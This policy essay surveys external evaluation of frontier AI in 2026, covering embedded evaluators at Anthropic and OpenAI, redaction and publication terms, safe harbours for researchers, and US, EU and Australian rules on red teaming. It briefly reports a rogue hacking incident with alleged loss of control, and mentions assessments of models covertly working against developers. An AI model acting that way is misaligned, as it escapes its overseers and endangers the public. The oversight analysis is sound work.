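The Hugging Face attack also led to more ambitious arrangements. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which can't be determined by testing a finished model.

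On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators see this information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

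Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about the architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for its rivals. But Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators are doing.

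METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, the scheme has three tiers:

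| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights. Anthropic wants newer partners to show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills before it expands their access and rights.

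This is a defensible way to build trust, but a tier 1 review gives much weaker assurance than a tier 3 one. If the company can block publication, readers may see only the favourable reviews. A company that cites an outside review should therefore state who had the final say over publishing it.

These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and that reports disclose any redactions or limits on access.

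### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training.

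| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
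| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and assess its monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings, after redaction |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. Each report will set out Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

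Under a stricter rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, a statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose the chatbot company worked under the same rule and an engineer told an evaluator that the dosing filter had been off for a weekend. The evaluator could publish this if they found it in the server logs or the company confirmed it. Otherwise, they could report only that the company had declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company from office gossip, but it can also let the company keep a true and awkward account out of the report.

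Apollo's access is also limited. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, it covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but again not merely because the information looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

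METR will have more freedom to choose its own priorities and experiments, but only for one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is less extensive than the one METR proposed in October.

Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's contracts of a year earlier, because OpenAI can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable. But they give OpenAI more freedom to redact than METR's terms give Anthropic. Anthropic has to fit each redaction into a category it defined beforehand, while OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove anything confidential, which could cover most of what a developer knows about its own models.

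### Is this really independent assessment?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics thought the November agreements fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

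If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may have a grievance, but he knows the arrangements firsthand.

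OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

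The reply about standards is fair, and Anthropic had made the same point in September. But the agreements don't meet the standard that Altman himself had set. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, made the same complaint, though he welcomed the agreements as valuable work by credible assessors that nobody had forced on OpenAI. *Mother Jones* was harsher, arguing that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what investigators examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

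Control over interviews matters most when something has gone wrong. If the chatbot company picks which engineers an evaluator meets, it can leave out the one who objected to the launch. It may do this unintentionally, since managers will naturally suggest the people who know the official account best.

Critics of Anthropic's scheme thought the team was too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that anything they didn't reach would go unreviewed. Global Security Mag published his comments in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, alongside those of John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the scheme exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. Krell preferred the scheme to nothing, but wanted more evaluators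 as the models become more capable.

A small team can learn a lot if it chooses what to read. Suppose evaluators draw 300 incident records at random from a complete list and find that the company handled every one properly. By the 3/n rule, the company probably mishandled no more than about 1% of the whole list. If the company picks the 300 records, the evaluators learn almost nothing about the rest. Random sampling doesn't help much with very rare events, because 1% of a list of 100,000 records is 1,000, and any one of those could be a disaster.

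Evaluators may also be less independent if the company they assess pays them. Anthropic requires evaluators not to depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, for the first phase of its work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads that work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but an assessor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh.

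METR is better protected. In *Featured Research*, METR states that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it can't study unreleased models without the developers' permission, so a company could still punish it by withdrawing access. Anthropic believes that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this kind of work. That funding wouldn't secure access to models, which probably requires a law or a binding contract.

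METR has also drawn criticism for its ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic, because both have links to the AI safety community. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

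A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at leading laboratories are well placed to evaluate models. Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the conflict of interest. Evaluators with these ties might go easy on their friends or exaggerate dangers they have spent years warning about.

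METR's conduct so far offers limited evidence of its independence. In November it published a study concluding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, but an Anthropic co-founder said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so publishing it was not much of a test. Having evaluators with different backgrounds examine the same claim would be a stronger safeguard. Companies currently choose all the evaluators, and a public body that decided which ones were competent could also prevent a developer from picking a friendly one.

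### What a report has to contain

Readers who can't see the evidence themselves need a report that lets them judge how good it is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers how developers report tests of whether a model knows things that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template. The standard asks for six kinds of information:

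- why the test is relevant to a threat, and what result would cause concern
- how the developer built and graded the test
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities
- the results, with their uncertainty
- how people performed on the same test, for comparison
- what the developer concluded, and how the results led to that conclusion

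Most of this would apply to the health chatbot. A report that "the chatbot refused 98% of dangerous requests" would leave out nearly all of these details. A better report would include them, along with the testers' skill, time and number of attempts, which a standard for fixed tests doesn't emphasise.

STREAM, like the questions Feffer and colleagues proposed for red teams, covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by thoroughly describing a bad test.

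Developers generally disclose much less than they could. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score them out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One item in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers which of several methods the developer uses to acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models.

In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release. The average fell partly because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM's score is more informative because it shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business,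 though it doesn't show that IBM's models are safer.

### Keeping some findings secret

Some findings are information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spreads, such as the exact wording of a working attack. Other information is secret for commercial reasons, such as a company's training methods. Commercial secrets can also be hazardous if they let competitors build dangerous models sooner.

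But a company can use either reason to hide something embarrassing. A redaction note makes this harder because readers can see what kind of information is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

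METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a much harder test of the approach. It opens with a note disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

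Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to move faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that the study began well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it, so the study doesn't show how Anthropic will treat the team of six.

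McCandlish may well be right about the roadmap, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement. That is a lot to ask, because METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A redaction note can alert readers to this problem, but they still can't interpret the evidence for themselves.

The developer could also show the same evidence confidentially to a second evaluator or a government institute, which would then publish whether it agreed with the first evaluator. If two teams with different backgrounds reached the same conclusion separately, outsiders would have better reason to believe it, and the developer would not have to make any secrets public. However, sharing the secrets with more teams would increase the risk of a leak.

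Delaying publication works well for attacks that a developer can fix. In computer security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the fixed deadline keeps the company from delaying forever. Some weaknesses in AI models may have no complete repair. In that case, researchers can publish the type of weakness and how often attacks on it succeed, without the exact wording of the attacks.

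Secrets also become less dangerous with age. One of the contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A similar time limit would suit many redactions, as long as someone was responsible for releasing the text when the limit expired.

The chatbot company's contract with the red team could give the company 30 days to remove patients' data and working attacks from the report, but no right to cut anything else. The contract could also let the testers state how much the company had removed, and let the clinics' safety officer read the unedited report.

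### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

None of these arrangements helps a pharmacist who uses the chatbot at home and notices that it gives a dangerous dose. If she tries 50 variations of the question to see how often this happens, the company's software may flag her as an attacker and close her account. The company's terms of use may also forbid this testing, and in some countries she might worry about breaking computer misuse laws.

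Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that such fears discourage valuable research. Some developers run access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because the companies choose who takes part and the programmes lack funding and independence. They ask developers to promise two protections to researchers who test their products in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from legal action by the company, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts.

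A criminal could claim to be a researcher. A company can reduce this risk by protecting only people who follow published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other users' data alone. It could also let an independent body, such as a university, decide in advance who qualifies, or offer a proper appeal to anyone whose account it closes. The pharmacist probably wouldn't have registered before she noticed the problem, so the appeal matters more for people like her.

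Protecting testers is of little use if their reports get lost in a general complaints inbox. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) find that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind that of ordinary software flaws. They want researchers to use a standard form, so that developers can reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. They also want developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaw, including ones that aren't security problems, and to give safe harbour to the people who send them.

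Their third proposal is a shared system for passing reports to everyone who might be affected. In the agent competition in late 2025, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. If the pharmacist's report goes only to the chatbot company, the developer of the underlying model and the other companies that have built health products on that model may never hear of it.

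## Which laws and agreements require these assessments today?

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess some of the risks. Only the EU's law expressly requires adversarial testing. The table compares these laws with two voluntary instruments and a bill before Congress. "Frontier model" is the American term for one of the most capable models.

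| Instrument | Who it binds | Does it name adversarial testing? | Impacts to assess | Who checks | What becomes public | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Yes | Systemic risks, including to health, rights and society | EU AI Office | The article requires no public report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
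| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of such models that sign it | Yes, among other methods | Four set risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | Summaries, where needed | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Catastrophic risk | State officials receive reports | Framework and model reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
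| New York RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | No | Catastrophic risk | A new state office | Framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | No | Catastrophic risk | Independent auditor, every year | Framework, model reports and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
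| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, voluntarily | No | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical threats | Internal team, outside evaluator and board committee | Nothing specified | None | Signed September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, according to size | It fixes no method | Catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers | Information about models | Not yet law | Pending |

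None of these would bind the health chatbot's maker, because it licenses its model from someone else, but they may well bind the model's developer.

### What the EU requires of model developers

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

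The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. If one model gave the same bad advice about chest pain in hundreds of health products, its developer might have to treat that as a systemic risk. But the developer could reply that much weaker models make the same mistake, so the risk doesn't come from advanced abilities.

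The Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply with the Act. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter agrees to assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks. It must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 another way.

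*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU. It finds that the EU gives rights and risk controls a clear legal basis, but that its system depends on technical standards that are still incomplete and on authorities having enough staff. Until those standards are complete, a developer and the AI Office could disagree about how much adversarial testing is enough.

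Possible fines are much larger in the EU than in the United States. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU. In Illinois, it could be fined at most $3 million (0.015% of its turnover) for a repeated violation.

In the EU, most broader impact analysis falls under the fundamental rights assessment that Article 27 of the AI Act will require from some organisations that use high-risk systems.

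### What three US states require

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer of such a model must publish a report on it. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or disclose them within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

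Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. They must send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally every three months.

The law's reach depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon capable of mass casualties, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

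Suppose the health chatbot's bad advice leads two people a month to delay treatment for a heart attack. After four years, that adds up to 96 people, almost twice the number in the definition. But SB 53 doesn't require the model's developer to assess this harm, because each delay is a separate incident and none involves a weapon, a crime or an escape.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

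Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. As National Law Review (2026) explains, large developers must register with the state from January 2027. From January 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs proven expertise in frontier model safety and can't have a financial conflict of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a summary of the findings, and send them to the state's attorney general and emergency agency.

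All three states require developers to assess only catastrophic risk, not unequal performance across languages, effects on jobs or users' growing dependence on a product. Reuel and colleagues found in their survey that developers already report little about most of these effects, and the new laws give them no reason to report more. States can deal with such harms under other laws, including those on consumer protection and civil rights, but usually only after people have suffered them.

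### Auditing a promise is not testing a model

Under SB 315, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own published framework, and whether the developer's internal controls work. Auditing compliance and controls is different from determining whether the model is dangerous.

Suppose one developer promises to make 10,000 attacks on each new model before release but makes only 9,000, while another promises 100 and makes all 100. An auditor would find only the first developer in breach, even though it tested its model far more thoroughly. A developer that fears penalties may therefore promise as little as it can.

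Illinois limits this problem by requiring the framework to cover a list of subjects, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model and uses outside evaluators. A developer that makes a material change to the framework must also publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders could then see that a developer had cut the number of test attacks it promised from 10,000 to 100, and ask why.

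An audit of this kind can still find serious problems, such as a company cancelling a test, running it on the wrong version or releasing the model before anyone had read the results. But if the framework doesn't say what happens after a bad result, a company can run every test it promised, fail most of them and still get a clean audit. The framework would be much stronger if it named a result that would stop the release, since the auditor could then check whether the company had complied.

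### Washington's voluntary accord

The federal government relies on companies' cooperation. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land (2026) describes this as a return to federal oversight after he repealed Biden's mandatory rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

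Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
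4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The layers are sensible, and the accord goes further than SB 53 by including an outside assessor. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how anyone should test a model. According to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the assessor is to judge whether controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so this assessment has the same weakness as auditing a company against its own framework. None of the four clauses mentions red teaming or requires the company to publish anything.

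Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as instructions for companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. That fairly describes the enforcement, though the companies acknowledged in the accord that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the House of Representatives would require outside checks nationwide. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It met opposition from House Democrats within hours.

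The sponsors then split the draft and, on 23 July, introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, which also appear in California's SB 813. The duties would depend on the developer's size.

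Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model of verification, says the bill sets one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government would license competing verifiers, let them choose and improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. This is closer to requiring developers to show that residual risk is acceptable than to requiring red teaming. If the bill works as Fathom describes, a developer couldn't pass verification just by keeping modest promises.

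However, much would depend on what the verifiers accepted as "adequate". Developers who can choose among competing verifiers have a reason to pick a lenient one, and the government might discover the leniency only after something has gone wrong. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement, though not every part of the bill. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

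In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. According to Trahan's office, the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, Illinois's annual audits might never begin.

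### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. ITPro reports that Bonta counted about 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

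The suit relies on general laws about public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. News reports mention no claim under SB 53, although the attack happened six months after that law took effect. This may be because SB 53 mainly punishes failures to publish, to report or to follow a framework, whereas Bonta's central complaint is that the testing itself was unsafe.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI use secure test environments and proper monitoring. He also wants the company to give up profits from practices he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $2,500 per violation. The maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is 400 times that, so the court order could matter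 far more than the fines.

OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified. It pointed out that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta still has to prove his allegations in court, but the case already shows that developers can face legal claims over how they test, even where no law specifies how they must do it.

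At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over its ordinary chatbot, alleging among other things that it harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice, the Associated Press reports. A broader impact analysis would examine these kinds of harm, which the frontier laws leave out.

Enforcement of SB 53 has been contested from the start. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI disputed this.

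### "Must" and "should"

The Australian Government's *Test for safety, robustness, and reliability*, part of a technical standard for government agencies, divides its tests into those that agencies "must" do and those they "should" do. This wording can determine whether an agency has to carry out red teaming.

| Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|
| Test speed and use of computing resources under different loads | Carry out adversarial testing, or red teaming, to find weaknesses in security and privacy |
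| Test safety measures with harmful or incorrect inputs and deliberate faults | |
| Test whether outputs stay reliable over long periods and in extreme conditions | |

An Australian health agency with its own chatbot would therefore have to test it with some harmful requests, but could decide not to hire anyone to try to get around its safeguards.

The standard also treats red teaming more narrowly than this field generally does, concentrating on security and privacy. Its examples include poisoning a model's training data, planting a hidden trigger and reconstructing private data from a finished model. An agency could follow even the optional part without checking whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

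There is a reasonable case for making red teaming optional, because an agency that uses AI to sort its post may not need it, and a strict rule could lead to hundreds of superficial exercises. But the standard could have made red teaming compulsory above a certain level of risk, as Canada ties its peer reviews to a system's impact level. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating recommendations and enforceable duties as equivalent, because the two can describe the same conduct but create different obligations.

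### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Companies had made similar promises to the White House before the 2026 accord. In 2023, 15 of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments, the first of which was to red-team their models, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done.

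They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

The average for red teaming was only 35%. Six companies scored zero, while OpenAI and Anthropic were the only ones to score 100%. The three questions about red teaming produced very different results:

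| Question | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the company red-team its own models? | 7 of 16 |
| Did it use outside red teamers? | 8 of 16 |
| Did its red teaming cover all the risks it had promised to cover? | 2 of 16 |

The companies' voluntary promise in 2023 covered risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that use tools or copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias and discrimination. On paper, it was therefore broader than the duties that California, New York and Illinois later imposed.

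Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. For most of the commitments, including red teaming, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as protecting the files of advanced models at companies that mostly didn't develop any. Even so, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public couldn't tell whether most of them had done the promised red teaming.

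The companies did best where disclosure helped them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. These six are mostly large companies with more staff to test models and write reports, so their higher average may not be due to membership.

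Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, suit each company's role, and require public reports. The 2026 accord doesn't do much better on any of these points. It gives no measure of success, applies the same four layers to the chipmaker Nvidia as to OpenAI, and sets no deadline for reporting.

OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November 2026, seven weeks after signing the accord, and said their work supported its commitments under that agreement, ITPro reports. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised embedded evaluators before they signed, so the accord may have changed little.

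### The case against mandates

Opponents of compulsory assessments argue that they cost too much for small developers and for those that release their models for anyone to download. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, which they can't do once other people have downloaded copies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains that critics considered this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

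California's SB 53 dropped the shutdown rule and put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A yearly audit that cost $2 million would take less than 0.4% of such a company's revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The revenue threshold therefore addresses most of the complaint about cost. However, a company with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. It would still have to publish a report on its model and disclose safety incidents, but wouldn't need a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

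Another objection is that nobody yet knows which tests to require. A legislature that required a particular test might force companies to keep using it long after it had stopped measuring anything useful. OpenAI recommended a new programming test in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. A legislature would probably have taken much longer to reverse such a decision. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

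This is a good argument against writing a specific test into law, but a weaker one against requiring testing at all. A law can require a developer to do adversarial testing, explain its methods and publish how much effort it made, while leaving the choice of attacks to experts. Article 55 comes close, but it doesn't require developers to publish the results.

Companies also complain about conflicting state rules. For example, the deadline for reporting most serious incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want uniform national standards to avoid such differences between states, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

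So far these differences are mostly a nuisance. A developer can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting every incident to each state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger. The complaint would be stronger if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, or if dozens of states each required a separate audit. A national law could prevent both problems, but its benefit to the public would depend on whether it was at least as strict as the state laws it replaced.

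### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of the state laws answer the claim that it is too early to regulate by pointing to the advice California sought before SB 53. Newsom asked a group of experts for guidance after vetoing SB 1047. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach in June, a few months before SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and 11 others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind laws like SB 53. Policymakers face an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, society may have no protection against serious harm. A law like SB 53 addresses this dilemma by producing the missing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own methods of managing risk and disclose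 the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check what the companies claim.

SB 53 doesn't choose the tests, which is a good answer to the objection that standards would be premature. Legislators also have a reason to start now, because they can't learn from incidents and assessments that companies keep to themselves. Ziosi and her co-writers call SB 53 a first step and say that California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

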